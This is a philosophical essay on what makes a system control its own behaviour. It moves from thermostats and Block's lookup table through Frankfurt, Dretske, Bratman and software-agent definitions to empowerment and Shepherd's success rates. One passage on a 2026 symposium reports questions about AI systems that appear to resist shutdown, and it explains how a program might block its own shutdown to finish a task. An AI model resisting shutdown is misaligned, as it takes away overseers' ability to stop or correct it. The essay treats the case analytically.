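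The requirement also admits some simple machines. A thermostat could record when people turn its dial and, after a week in which the household turned it down to 17 °C at ten every night, begin to make the change itself. It would then be revising its own schedule, but by a rule that it cannot revise. We could require that it be able to revise this rule too, but the same question would arise about the rule governing that revision, and people do not choose all of their ways of changing their minds either.

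A change to a plan seems to count as a revision only if it responds to how well the old plan was working. Rust that eats through a music box's pin changes the tune, and it comes from the box's own metal, but nobody would call the result a revised plan. The learning thermostat meets this condition only because people keep correcting it.

### The chess program and its queen

Besides including too much, the stored-plan criterion can exclude too much if it requires a system to hold an explicit instruction for whatever it does. Daniel Dennett gave the standard example in a review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975), which argued that having a belief or a desire involves having something like a sentence stored in the head. Dennett had heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could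 count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program, at any level, amounted to an instruction to get the queen out early.

Dennett did not explain how the tendency arose, but it is easy to invent a program that would have it. Suppose the program gives itself a point for every square that its pieces can move to. White and Black have each moved the pawn in front of the king forward two squares. White's queen, still on its starting square, can move to 4 squares. From the right-hand edge of the board, four squares up the diagonal, it could move to 13. A program that scores positions this way will tend to bring the queen out, although its code only counts squares.

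This is a good argument against looking for a separate stored instruction behind every regular behaviour. It is a weaker argument against stored plans in general, because the invented program does store a scoring rule that directs its play. A defender of the criterion can say that the programmer described the play at one level and the plan exists at another.

What the program controls also matters. It pursues mobility, and its early queen moves are a by-product. If an early queen move would reduce the number of squares its pieces can reach, the program will not make it. The code contains no rule about queens, and someone who watched only a few openings would mistake bringing the queen out early for the program's goal.

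Even so, the example counts against the stored-plan criterion as people would naturally apply it. The scoring rule contains no sequence of moves, so it is not a plan in the ordinary sense, or in Miller, Galanter and Pribram's sense of a hierarchy that fixes the order of operations. The program works out each move when the position arises, from the rule and the pieces on the board. If this is control, then control does not need an explicit plan for the behaviour.

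### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block's lookup-table machine has the reverse combination, with an explicit entry for everything it will ever do. Block described it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) as a counterexample to the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can converse sensibly on any subject. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches its list of sensible conversations for one that begins with that sentence, and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the test ends.

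The machine would pass, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence of its own, because any intelligence it showed belonged to the programmers who had chosen the conversations. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

This counts against purely behavioural criteria, including those based on what a system would do in other circumstances. If the judge had typed something else, the machine would have answered that sensibly too, up to the length that its list covers. Nobody could ever build such a machine, but Block replied that a definition of intelligence has to get possible cases right, whether or not anyone could build them. That seems correct for definitions, but the impossibility still matters for evidence. Because no such list could be built, a real machine that holds long and sensible conversations must be doing something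 other than looking up whole conversations. So behaviour can be good evidence of how a system works inside, even if it does not settle the matter by definition.

The same machine also gives a reason to doubt that storage itself gives a system control over its behaviour. Its list is separate from the part that searches it. It consults the list at every turn, and the line it uses depends on what the judge has just typed, so it meets even the version of the consulting requirement that excluded the music box. Of the requirements considered above, it fails only the requirement that a system revise its plan. If it has no more control over its conversation than a music box has over its tune, then a larger store and a better index are not enough to give a system control over its behaviour.

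Block was writing about intelligence, however, so applying his case to control requires further argument. The machine's replies depend on the conversation much as a thermostat's switching depends on the temperature, so it is less obvious that the machine lacks control than that it lacks intelligence. But it clearly plays no part in deciding what to say, because its programmers chose every reply beforehand.

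Multiplication gives a small, feasible example of the contrast. A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries. The method children learn at school fits on a page and gives the same answers. It also works for four-digit numbers, which the table does not cover, though it takes a little longer.

A repaired criterion therefore has to distinguish the chess program from the lookup table by something other than how much each one stores. The chess program has no instruction about its queen but can respond to positions that nobody foresaw, whereas the table can respond only to cases for which it has an instruction. The criterion would have to depend on how a system combines what it stores with what it currently detects, and on whether this produces a response that nobody entered in advance.

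Even that would not be enough, because the designer also chose the chess program's scoring rule, and something has to make the resulting moves the program's own doing and not just indirectly the designer's. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, holds that whether something is an agent depends on whether it can have a certain kind of perspective, and that having a perspective is more basic than having goals or intentions. If he is right, finding a goal written inside a machine would not be enough to show that the goal was the machine's.

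## 1978 to 1988: guidance by the agent and learned internal causes

A person's wish can cause the movement that would fulfil it without the person controlling that movement. Donald Davidson gave the standard example in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so badly that he loses his grip, although he never chose to let go.

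The example caused trouble for Davidson's own theory. Davidson had held since 1963 that you do something intentionally only if a suitable reason causes it (Di Nucci 2013, *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*). This reason combines a wish, or some other favourable attitude, with a belief that the action will satisfy it. For example, you flip a switch because you want light and believe that flipping the switch will produce it. The climber has a wish and a belief of this kind, and they cause him to open his hands, but in the wrong way. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

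The route can also go wrong after the body has moved. A gunman shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. In 1994, Alfred Mele and Paul Moser tried to exclude such cases by requiring the agent to follow a plan contained in the intention. The gunman planned to kill his enemy with the bullet, so under this requirement he did not kill him intentionally when the pigs trampled him.

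Di Nucci objects that this replaces the intention to kill with a narrower one, and that even a perfect match with the plan is not enough. In his example, Ian shoots at Jen, and an invisible superhero takes hold of the bullet halfway and steers it exactly where Ian meant it to go. Everything happens as Ian planned, but he does not control the shot. A plan can cause some behaviour and match the result without directing that behaviour, so a stored-plan criterion has to define what it means for a plan to direct behaviour.

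Markus Schlosser suggested in 2007 that the climber's wish causes the movement, but not because of its content, since nervousness opens his hands and nervousness has no content. This seems right about the climber, because his hands would have gone slack in the same way if he had been equally horrified by the thought of cutting the rope. But Torbjörn Tännsjö replied that when you kick a ball, your desire to kick it also causes many small leg movements that you never thought about, so the content of a desire cannot account for every detail of a controlled movement.

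Di Nucci concludes that the agent lacks control in all these cases, and that philosophers should study control directly instead of repairing causal theories. It is plausible that the agent lacks control, but this doesn't show that causes are irrelevant, because control may consist in the right causes operating during the movement.

### Frankfurt's coasting driver

Harry Frankfurt had already discussed control in a 1978 paper, later reprinted as *The problem of action* (1988). He accepted that actions probably have causes, as other events do, but denied that an action must have any particular kind of causal history. He objected that if only the causes before a movement matter, a person could lose all connection with his body at the moment his action begins. For Frankfurt, whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person guides it while it is happening.

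This criticism is not entirely fair to causal theories. The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* point out that an intention can continue to have an effect throughout an action. Someone swimming the English Channel keeps going because she still intends to reach the other side, and if she gives up that intention, she climbs aboard the boat.

Frankfurt explained guidance through the wider idea of purposive behaviour, which has two conditions. First, something must be ready to adjust the behaviour to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. Second, whatever explains the interference must not also explain the adjustment. The second condition serves much the same purpose as Nagel's orthogonality requirement and also excludes the marble in a bowl.

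An agent can guide a movement without making any adjustments to it. Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he does not intervene. He is still guiding the car, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and is in a position to do so. An observer who recorded only the driver's behaviour could not tell that he was guiding the car, since a sleeping driver might sit just as still on a straight road.

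The same test applies to the climber. Suppose that, just as his hands begin to open, he sees that the man below has found a foothold and needs the rope for only a few more seconds. If he is letting go deliberately, he can tighten his grip again, but if nervousness is making his hands open, he can't, or at least not reliably.

Not all purposive behaviour is action. When the light fades, your pupils usefully widen to let more in, but a mechanism inside you guides this movement, rather than you. Frankfurt distinguished such movements from those the agent guides, and he insisted that the distinction applies to animals too. A spider walking along the ground moves its own legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider is not walking.

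Frankfurt said that when we act, the activity of the mechanism that makes the adjustments is our guidance, and we do not normally guide the mechanism itself. This avoids a regress in which every act of control needs an earlier one. But a mechanism also adjusts the pupil, and its activity is not our guidance. Frankfurt gave no clear rule for when a mechanism's activity counts as the whole creature's guidance, so he may have assumed the difference between a creature and a mechanism inside it rather than explained it. The rule can't require deliberation or a capacity to give reasons, because he thought the same distinction applies to spiders. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* quotes him as saying that "the two contrasts are the same" for spiders and for people.

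So the difference is mostly assumed. One could try to fill the gap by saying that a creature guides a movement when it can adjust the movement to its other concerns. A spider can stop walking when it detects prey or danger, but a person cannot keep their pupils narrow to look different in a photograph. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler looks to psychological research for an account of guidance by the individual, which seems sensible.

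Other objections concern the driver's readiness to intervene. *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023) sets out two of Mele's counterexamples. In the first, a mind-reading demon would paralyse the driver if he decided to brake. He never decides to, and Mele thinks he is coasting purposively even though he was never in a position to intervene. In the second, a reckless driver has resolved to coast no matter what. He is not prepared to intervene, yet he also seems to be coasting purposively.

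Carter answers the second case by taking "prepared" to mean only "able". The reckless driver might well brake if he saw his family in the road. This reading is reasonable, although it makes Frankfurt's phrase weaker than it sounds. The demon is harder for Frankfurt to dismiss, because he had used a similar device himself. In 1969 he described a person who decides on his own to do something, while a hidden intervener stands ready to force the same decision if he wavers. Frankfurt held that such a person can be responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci argues elsewhere that this example and the guidance account are incompatible.

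Frankfurt may be able to answer this objection. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if you dropped it. Similarly, the driver with the demon still has the skill, the working brakes and the attention that would normally let him intervene, and the demon only prevents them from having their effect. This reply makes guidance depend on the driver's present organisation as well as on what would happen if he tried to brake, so Frankfurt's criterion becomes partly structural.

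A different kind of case suggests that requiring guidance is too strict. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, contrasts a leopard, which may guide its attack from start to finish, with a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly. The frog's strike, like the snake's strike that Rosenblueth and colleagues described, may be an action even if the animal can't correct it once it starts. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, also finds problems in later theories that extend Frankfurt's idea to habitual and automatic actions.

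The thermostat's switching is purposive by Frankfurt's definition. An open window explains why the room gets colder, but the sensor and the wiring explain why the heater comes on. Still, a mechanism guides the switching, and nothing in his account identifies this guidance as an agent's. The thermostat is therefore like the pupil, except that the pupil is part of a creature that guides other things.

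### Dennett's aeroplane and spacecraft

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, Daniel Dennett defined control by saying that for A to control B, A must be able to drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Gentry later borrowed this definition for *Extended Control Systems*. It requires a range of states that B can be in, some way for A to move B among them, and something in A that amounts to wanting one state instead of another.

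A boy flying a radio-controlled model aeroplane meets all three requirements. He can make it climb, dive or turn as he likes. Suppose the transmitter works up to 500 metres. At 600 metres the wind, the engine and the position of the rudder still cause everything the plane does, but the boy can no longer make it turn. The plane's movements can therefore be caused without being under his control, which was Dennett's main point against people who think that our past would control us in a fully caused world.

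The boy also needs information. If the plane is inside a cloud, he can still move the rudder, but he does not know which way. Dennett (2019) makes the same point about the pilot of a military drone, who needs feedback about the effects of every push on the joystick.

Distance can make this feedback too slow to be useful. Dennett's example was a spacecraft that had travelled so far from Earth that its engineers could no longer steer it by radio, so they gave it control of itself. If a lander is 300 million kilometres away, a picture of a boulder beneath it takes about 17 minutes to reach Earth, and the command to avoid the boulder takes another 17. The command arrives about half an hour after the lander has touched down, possibly on the boulder. A computer on board can make the same correction in a fraction of a second.

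The engineers chose the computer's aims. But once the craft is on its own, they can't drive it into a different state they now prefer, while the craft can drive itself into many states as conditions require. Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish have since been working on a similar thought experiment, in which they move a drone pilot's controls on board step by step until the drone is the only agent controlling it.

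The environment constantly affects us, but by this definition it does not control us, because it has no aims. Rain can drive you indoors, for example, without aiming to. Suppose instead that a neighbour with a garden hose wants you indoors. If you put up an umbrella, she points the hose lower, and if you walk round the house, she follows. Even if you end up equally wet and indoors in both cases, they differ in what you can do about them, because the neighbour, unlike the rain, responds to your attempts to escape.

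The definition handles the simple artefacts fairly well. The weight in a loaded die only favours the six, so it cannot make the die land on whichever face is wanted. The music box can play only its tune. The thermostat has some control over the room's temperature but none over its own target, because it can't turn its dial.

Most of the difficulty is in the word "wants". If storing a target counts as wanting, many machines have control. If wanting requires more, we need a theory of wanting before we can apply the definition to difficult cases. Dennett's theory was that a system has wants if treating it as having them is a reliable way to predict what it does. This makes the test largely behavioural and leaves few sharp distinctions between the thermostat, the spacecraft and the boy.

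### Bratman's plans

People often have conflicting desires and need some way to stop weighing them. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that they do this by forming intentions, which are typically parts of larger plans. On his account, a plan is a kind of commitment, unlike a desire or a prediction.

Suppose you decide on Monday to visit your sister on Saturday. You may also want to stay at home that day, and it is normal to have both desires. But your decision settles whether you will go, so you stop weighing the two desires against each other. The plan is partial, since you have not decided whether to take the train or drive.

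Once you have decided, you have to work out before Saturday how to get there. The decision also rules out options that do not fit with it, so when a friend invites you to lunch on Saturday, you turn him down without weighing the lunch against the visit from scratch. Your plans, unlike your desires, have to be consistent with one another and with your beliefs.

People also tend not to reconsider their plans. If you reconsidered yours every time someone mentioned a pleasant way to spend Saturday, you would never buy a ticket, and your sister could not rely on you. But if she rang on Friday to say she had flu, you would have good reason to reconsider. Bratman held that people have limited time and attention for deliberation, and that fairly stable plans let them use their earlier thinking and coordinate with others.

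This is why a plan in Bratman's sense is more than a stored instruction. The pins in a music box also resist change, but only because metal is hard. The music box does not use them to reason about means or to rule out alternatives. Miller, Galanter and Pribram use "intention" for part of a Plan already under way, whereas Bratman focuses on how an intention affects a person's reasoning, often long before any movement begins.

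This account does not define plans as exclusively human. In 1988 Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack described a design for an artificial agent with limited time to reason. The design has two mechanisms that a lookup table lacks: a filter that normally removes options incompatible with the agent's existing plans, and an override that lets an unusually important option through.

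By this standard the thermostat has no plans. It never settles whether to aim for 20 °C or 18 °C, and it never chooses how to reach the temperature it is set to. The spider probably does not plan either, and Ferrero lists planning among the features that distinguish full human agency from purposive behaviour more generally. So Bratman's account explains an especially developed kind of self-control, and it would exclude too much as a test for all control.

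Bratman's account of plans doesn't remove the problem of deviant causation either. A climber who has firmly decided to let go at the count of three may be so unnerved by the decision that he loses his grip at the count of two. He has a plan in Bratman's full sense, but the plan doesn't control his hands when his grip fails.

### Dretske's two kinds of cause

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) addresses why an internal state causes one movement and not another, a question mostly left aside in the other accounts. Dretske first redefined behaviour as the process in which an internal cause, C, produces a movement, M. The behaviour is therefore C's causing M, not M itself.

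A triggering cause makes the process happen now by bringing about C, while a structuring cause is whatever made the system such that C produces M rather than something else. In Lockery and Stich's example of a thermostat wired to a garage door, the triggering cause was obviously the warming air, but the structuring cause was puzzling.

In an ordinary thermostat, the triggering cause is the falling temperature, which bends a metal strip that switches on the heater. The structuring cause is the work of a designer and an electrician, who wanted a warm room, knew that the strip's shape depends on the temperature, and connected it to the heater for that reason. The strip indicates the temperature, in the sense that its shape varies reliably with it, but this fact explains the wiring only because somebody knew it and used it.

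Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a bar while a tone is sounding, and nothing if it presses in silence. The tone produces a state C in the rat's nervous system, and pressing the bar is M. At first C has no special connection with M. If C occurs 100 times during training, 95 of them while the tone is sounding, and the rat presses each time, it gets food 95 times and the connection from C to M grows stronger. If C were unrelated to the tone, and the tone sounded half the time, the same 100 presses would bring food only about 50 times, no more than pressing at random.

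After training, a new tone is the triggering cause of a press. The structuring cause is the rat's history of reward, in which it mattered that C indicated the tone. So the content of the rat's own state, meaning what it carries information about, helps explain why that state causes the movement. Dretske thought this was how beliefs can explain behaviour, and that the rat's desire for food explains why food worked as a reward. For the thermostat, the designer's beliefs and desires provide this explanation.

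This gives a historical criterion of self-control, although Dretske's subject was how reasons explain behaviour. On this criterion, a system controls its behaviour if it has learned to respond as it does because of what its internal states indicate. The thermostat, the die and the music box do not meet this criterion.

Much instinctive behaviour also fails Dretske's criterion. Some moths dive when they hear the ultrasonic calls of a hunting bat. Natural selection explains why there are moths with nerves connected in this way, but Dretske argued that it does not explain why a particular moth's nerves are connected that way. The moth inherited the connection rather than acquiring it because of what its own states indicated. This is a serious problem for the criterion if we think, with Frankfurt, that a spider guides its legs whether or not it ever learned to walk.

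Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, accepts that kind of consequence and holds that nothing is an agent unless it has acquired control by learning. On this view, humans are not agents at birth. He illustrates the idea with a simple learning program in an "invasion game". An attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves one step, and the program has to block the attacker by moving to the same place. The program starts with no information about what the arrows mean.

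In a simplified version of the program, both moves start with a weight of 1 for each arrow, so each has a probability of 1/2. Each successful block adds 1 to the weight of the move that produced it. After nine successful moves to the left in response to the left arrow, the weights for that arrow are 10 and 1, and the program responds to it by moving left with a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. The designers wrote the learning rule, but the program's experience determined which arrow leads to which move. If the attacker had used the arrows in reverse, the same rule would have produced the opposite response. Räz adds that being affected by the past is not enough for control, which fits the case of the rusting music box.

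### The duplicate and the trainer

In 1987 Davidson imagined Swampman, a perfect copy of a person assembled by chance when lightning hits a swamp. Suppose lightning assembles a copy of the trained rat in the same way. When the tone sounds, the copy presses the bar as the original would. It stops if somebody removes the bar and tries another route if somebody blocks its way. But it has never learned anything, so on the historical criterion it does not control what it does.

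This is hard to believe, because the copy has everything that lets the original rat correct its movements, and no examination of the rats could tell them apart. Both rats pass Frankfurt's test for guiding their movements.

Dretske later defended the view that representation depends on history. He imagined lightning assembling, by chance, a copy of a real car, except that the pointer on its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. He thought that we could not call this gauge broken, because nothing had given it the job of showing the fuel level. This is a fair point about what a part is for, but a rat whose states have no proper function can still steer round an obstacle.

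The better reply is probably to limit the claim. History explains why a system is organised as it is and whose reasons shaped it. Whether the system can now bring its behaviour into line with a target is a separate question, and the copy seems able to do this from the start. It will also begin to acquire its own history as soon as it presses the bar, whether or not it gets food.

Training by others raises the opposite worry, because the rat has the right kind of history but someone else arranged it. An experimenter wanted the rat to press a bar when a tone sounds, and she chose the tone, the bar and the reward to produce that behaviour. Her reasons seem to explain the rat's wiring just as the electrician's reasons explain the thermostat's.

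A defender of Dretske can answer that the two cases differ when somebody makes a mistake. If the electrician wrongly believes that a strip of plain brass bends with the temperature, he can still connect it to the heater, because his false belief is enough to produce the wiring. The rat's learning, however, depends partly on what its own states indicate. If the rat is deaf, so that nothing in it indicates the tone, it will not learn to press when the tone sounds, even if the experimenter believes it can hear and rewards it all week.

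This is a good reply, but the line it draws is less definite than it first appears. Imagine a more careful electrician who tries fifty different strips, watches what the heater does with each, and keeps the one that holds the room closest to 20 °C. What a strip indicates then directly affects which strip he keeps, whatever he believes about metals. He is selecting by performance, which is close to training, yet few people would say that the thermostat had come to control itself.

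Unlike that thermostat, the rat also has wants. It wanted food before the experimenter arrived, and she could train it only because it did. But this defence is much weaker for a machine like Räz's program, whose designers chose both what would count as a reward and the rule for learning from it.

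## 1995 to 2024: what makes the control the system's own

In the 1990s, programmers began to call some of their programs "agents", and colleagues asked how these differed from ordinary software. Most answers mentioned the program's own control or goals. But somebody had always written the program and usually chosen its goals too, which raises the same difficulty as Räz's learning program.

### Agents in software

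*Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) lists four properties of an agent, and this list became a common starting point. The first is autonomy, which means that the agent works without direct human intervention and has some kind of control over its actions and internal state. The agent also communicates with other agents and possibly with people, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

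Control over actions has a fairly definite meaning for a programmer. In much ordinary software, when one part of a program calls a procedure in another, the procedure runs. A call to an agent is a request, and the agent's own code determines whether to act on it. The distinction is useful, but a programmer also wrote the agent's rule for accepting or refusing requests.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared about ten definitions and then offered their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and in a way that affects what it will sense later. They wanted to exclude ordinary programs, such as a payroll program, which fails because the payslips it prints do not normally change the data it will read next month, and because it runs once and then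 stops until someone runs it again. A spell checker that you run on a finished letter fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects your spelling as you type might qualify.

The thermostat also passes, and so does a bacterium. Franklin and Graesser accepted both results, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes, and expected others to add requirements for particular purposes. This is reasonable for a classification, but the words "own agenda" exclude almost nothing, because Franklin and Graesser allowed an agenda to consist of goals that somebody else had designed in. In that sense the payroll program has an agenda too, and only its lack of feedback and continuity rules it out. They explain "autonomous" by saying that the agent exercises control over its own actions, but that control is what needs explaining.

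Belief-desire-intention programs seem to offer more, because they represent their goals explicitly. Computer scientists developed them from the late 1980s, drawing partly on Bratman's account of plans. Such a program stores its goals, its beliefs about its surroundings, and its intentions, which are the plans it is currently carrying out. It chooses these plans from a library that a programmer has written. Each plan specifies the goal it serves, a condition for using it and a series of steps.

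Imagine an office robot that has to take a letter to room 12. Its library holds two plans for this goal. The corridor plan applies if the corridor is clear, and the yard plan applies if something is blocking it. One cycle of the program might go like this:

1. The camera shows a ladder across the corridor, so the program replaces the belief "corridor clear" with "corridor blocked".
2. It searches the library for plans that serve the goal of delivering the letter, and finds both.
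3. It checks their conditions against its beliefs. Only the yard plan applies.
4. It adopts the yard plan as an intention and carries out the first step, which is to drive to the side door.
5. It returns to the camera and starts the next cycle.

The program checks its surroundings after every step, so it can detect that the side door is locked. The yard plan then fails. If the ladder is still there, no other plan applies, and the program drops the goal or tries again later, depending on what the programmer specified.

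This is a very good example of a stored plan, because the plans are separate from the part that carries them out and the program consults them in light of present conditions. Somebody wrote every plan in the library beforehand, as with Block's list of conversations, but the comparison is a little unfair because a step in a plan can itself be a goal for which the program has to find another plan. If a plan has three such steps and the library holds four plans for each, the program can carry it out in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways, and nobody need have thought about most of them. Still, the robot has the goal of delivering the letter only because somebody gave it that goal.

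In 2004, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined an agent as something interactive (it and its environment can act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside event prompting the change) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes). The definition does not mention goals. Whether something has these three properties depends on the "level of abstraction", roughly the set of features an observer has chosen to record.

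Whether a thermostat that learns a household's habits is adaptable depends on the level at which it is described. Over one evening, it seems to follow a fixed schedule. Over a month, it is adaptable, because people's use of the dial changes the schedule. At the level of its code, it is not adaptable, because the learning rule never changes.

Floridi and Sanders accepted this relativity, which is less arbitrary than it sounds. Temperature is real, even though a gas has one only at a level of description that ignores individual molecules. The relativity is awkward for the question of self-control, though, because closing the lid on a device hides its learning rule from us without giving the device any more control over itself.

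So none of these definitions explains "own". If it means only that the controlling part is inside the system, the loaded die qualifies. If it means that the goal originated with the system, no program with an assigned goal qualifies, and people may not qualify either, since many of their goals come from genes, parents and teachers.

### Goals that come from staying alive

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a biological account of how a system can have goals of its own that no one chose. On their account, an agent's goals come from what it has to do to continue existing. An agent must have individuality, which means that its own activity separates it from its surroundings, as when a bacterium builds and repairs its membrane. Its interaction with those surroundings must be asymmetric, meaning that the agent sometimes initiates changes in how the two affect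 each other. Finally, the agent must be able to manage this interaction well or badly by a standard that its own self-maintenance sets. By that standard, a starving bacterium that swims away from sugar is doing badly, regardless of what any observer thinks.

The thermostat arguably meets the condition about interaction, since it switches the heater. But we decide whether the heater counts as part of the thermostat, and if the room falls to 5 °C, this harms only the people in it, not the thermostat. This account therefore explains better than any of the software definitions why the target of 20 °C belongs to the household and not to the device.

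Barandiaran applied much the same conditions to AI at a Canadian symposium in May 2026. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that he argued living organisms meet them in ways that current AI systems do not. In his view, language models have remarkable abilities with language but lack a self-maintaining organisation for which some outcomes matter. He suggested that contemporary AI may be better understood as intelligence without agency.

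At the same symposium, audience members asked about AI systems that appear to resist shutdown, which some participants thought might indicate an emerging form of agency. Resisting shutdown would probably not be enough on Barandiaran's account. A program might block its own shutdown simply because it can't finish a task once it is off, not because it produces or repairs the things it depends on. But the three conditions as stated don't mention living matter, so a machine that did produce and repair those things could perhaps qualify.

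Clémence Bergerot, a doctoral researcher, found a partial match in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Such a program has a boundary, affects its environment and does better or worse as measured by its reward. But according to Facal, she considers these features rudimentary because designers fix the boundary and specify the reward.

Bergerot also discussed empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its environment. When each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about. For example, a robot on a square grid might be able to move one square in any of four directions or stay put. In open space it can reach five squares, so its empowerment over one move is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so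 it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A robot built to increase its empowerment will leave the corner without anyone giving it a destination. Bergerot pointed out, however, that this shifts attention from goals to control itself. The designers also still chose empowerment as the quantity for the robot to increase.

One might reply to Barandiaran that self-maintenance is irrelevant to control. A woman on hunger strike controls her refusal to eat, even while it threatens her life. Dennett's distant spacecraft can steer round a boulder, and being able to replace its worn parts would not improve its steering. A bacterium that can no longer repair its membrane will soon die, but until then it may well steer towards sugar as accurately as before.

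A defender can say that the account concerns whether the goals are the system's own, not how well it achieves them. The hunger striker would still be a problem, because her goal does not come from keeping her body going. Barandiaran and others have extended the idea to habits, which also persist only while someone keeps practising them, and a political commitment may persist in a similar way. But this extension no longer uses survival as the standard, which makes the account much less clear.

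The account also identifies agents better than it identifies their acts. A cough clears the airway and helps keep a person alive, but people do not control most of their coughs. So the reply seems right about control, even if self-maintenance explains why some goals belong to a system.

### A flock and a steered ship

Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, distinguishes self-organising systems, such as termite colonies and schools of fish, from self-governing ones, such as a ship. A flock of starlings would also be self-organising, since it can turn almost at once even though each bird seems only to adjust its flight to a few neighbours. When a ship turns, somebody has usually collected bearings, marked a position on a chart and ordered the turn. Ismael argues that this difference is real and that no science of complex systems can do without it.

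Ismael uses "the ship" to mean the vessel together with its crew and instruments. Crew members take sightings and readings without knowing what the others are doing. The officers use these to mark the ship's position on a map, compare it with the destination and choose a direction. The crew then sets the sails and rudder, the ship moves, and the crew takes the next sightings from a new place. Even the officers need not picture the whole operation. The map is the centre of the operation, because information from all over the ship comes together there and shapes the orders. Ismael calls this cycle a self-representational loop, since the map shows where the ship itself is.

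The arrangement makes a ship flexible. Suppose a ship is sailing north when its crew sights a lighthouse straight ahead. The ship turns right if it is bound for a harbour to the east, but left if the officers have just changed the destination to a harbour in the west. In a self-organising system, the same local stimulus tends to have the same effect each time. Training can change that effect, as it did with the rat that learned to press a bar, but only slowly and after repeated rewards. Ismael's self-governing systems change their responses as quickly as their situation changes.

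Systems with a central controller are also easier to influence from outside. A legislature that wants a chain of shops to stop selling bullets can order the head office to arrange this, but an ant colony has no head office to receive such an order.

Dennett denied any sharp line between systems that literally make decisions and systems we only describe that way. He often compared the mind to a termite colony, partly because no single part of the brain is in charge. Ismael replies that the map could be a pattern spread over many parts. On this view, what matters is that a person integrates information and acts on the result, however simple the individual nerve cells are.

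This is a fair reply, but it makes Ismael's distinction harder to apply. When food runs short, the separate cells of a slime mould release a chemical that guides them to a common meeting point. The chemical's concentration also carries information about the whole group, so the distinction must separate it from a distributed map. Ismael answers that the chemical acts on each cell directly and in a fixed way, whereas a self-governing system represents the world separately from its own position in it, so it can combine new readings with stored information and work out what to do. This criterion concerns internal structure, and she concedes that complicated behaviour does not show that a system meets it.

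Ismael also gives a reason for excluding clocks. Once a clockmaker has built a clock and walked away, neither affects the other, so we can describe them separately. But the ship and its map continually affect each other, and neither would behave as it does without the other.

One of her examples, however, raises the question of ownership again. She counts a missile that navigates by onboard GPS as self-governing, though she also writes that self-governing systems form goals. The missile works out its own route, but somebody else chose the target. Her account explains what makes the control a system's own much better than it explains what makes the goals its own.

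### Success across circumstances

Joshua Shepherd begins his account of control with a case of luck. Frankie, a hopeless baseball player, shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run, exactly as he intended. To judge how much control he had, we should ask how often he would succeed if the ball came in slightly faster or lower, or if his muscles were a little more tired. Shepherd turned this idea into a definition in his 2014 paper *The Contours of Control* and refined it in *The Shape of Agency* (2021).

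The definition applies to a particular plan, standard of success and set of circumstances. An agent's degree of control is the proportion of those circumstances in which it meets the standard. The plan must help cause the behaviour every time. The circumstances must also be well selected, which means, among other things, that there must be enough of them that adding more would make little difference.

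In Shepherd's example, Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times, comes within one inch of it 46 times and comes within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is therefore 0.11 for hitting the bullseye, 0.46 for coming within an inch and 0.82 for coming within five inches.

The choice of circumstances matters just as much. Suppose a householder wants the bedroom within a degree of 20 °C at eight in the morning and tries out a thermostat and a timer, with these results:

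| Circumstances | Thermostat succeeds | Timer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary January mornings | 49 times (0.98) | 45 times (0.90) |
| 50 mornings after someone left a window open | 42 times (0.84) | 3 times (0.06) |
| All 100 mornings | 91 times (0.91) | 48 times (0.48) |

On ordinary mornings they perform about equally well. Averaging over all 100 gives the timer 0.48, which isn't its success rate in either situation and obscures why it fails. Shepherd therefore prefers a profile of success rates for different kinds of circumstance, and resists the idea that an agent has one basic level of control. In one of his basketball examples, a player who normally makes 91% of his free throws has missed his last three and is now very nervous, with the game depending on the next shot. His success rates when calm and when nervous are both informative.

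For Shepherd, an agent exercises the control it has only when its behaviour comes about by the causal route that normally produces its successes. This condition excludes Davidson's climber, because a grip that fails from nerves will rarely fail when and how the climber planned. But "normally" here is statistical. If a climber's nerves made his grip fail exactly as planned every time, the definition would seem to credit him with control over a movement he could not stop.

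A success rate can also be high because the task is easy. If you throw a fair die planning not to get a six, you will succeed five times out of six. Taken literally, the definition gives you a degree of control of about 0.83, slightly more than Bill has over landing within five inches. The obvious remedy is to check whether a different plan would have changed the result. Here it would not, because the die will show a six one time in six even if you want a six. Dennett's definition of control already requires this influence over the result.

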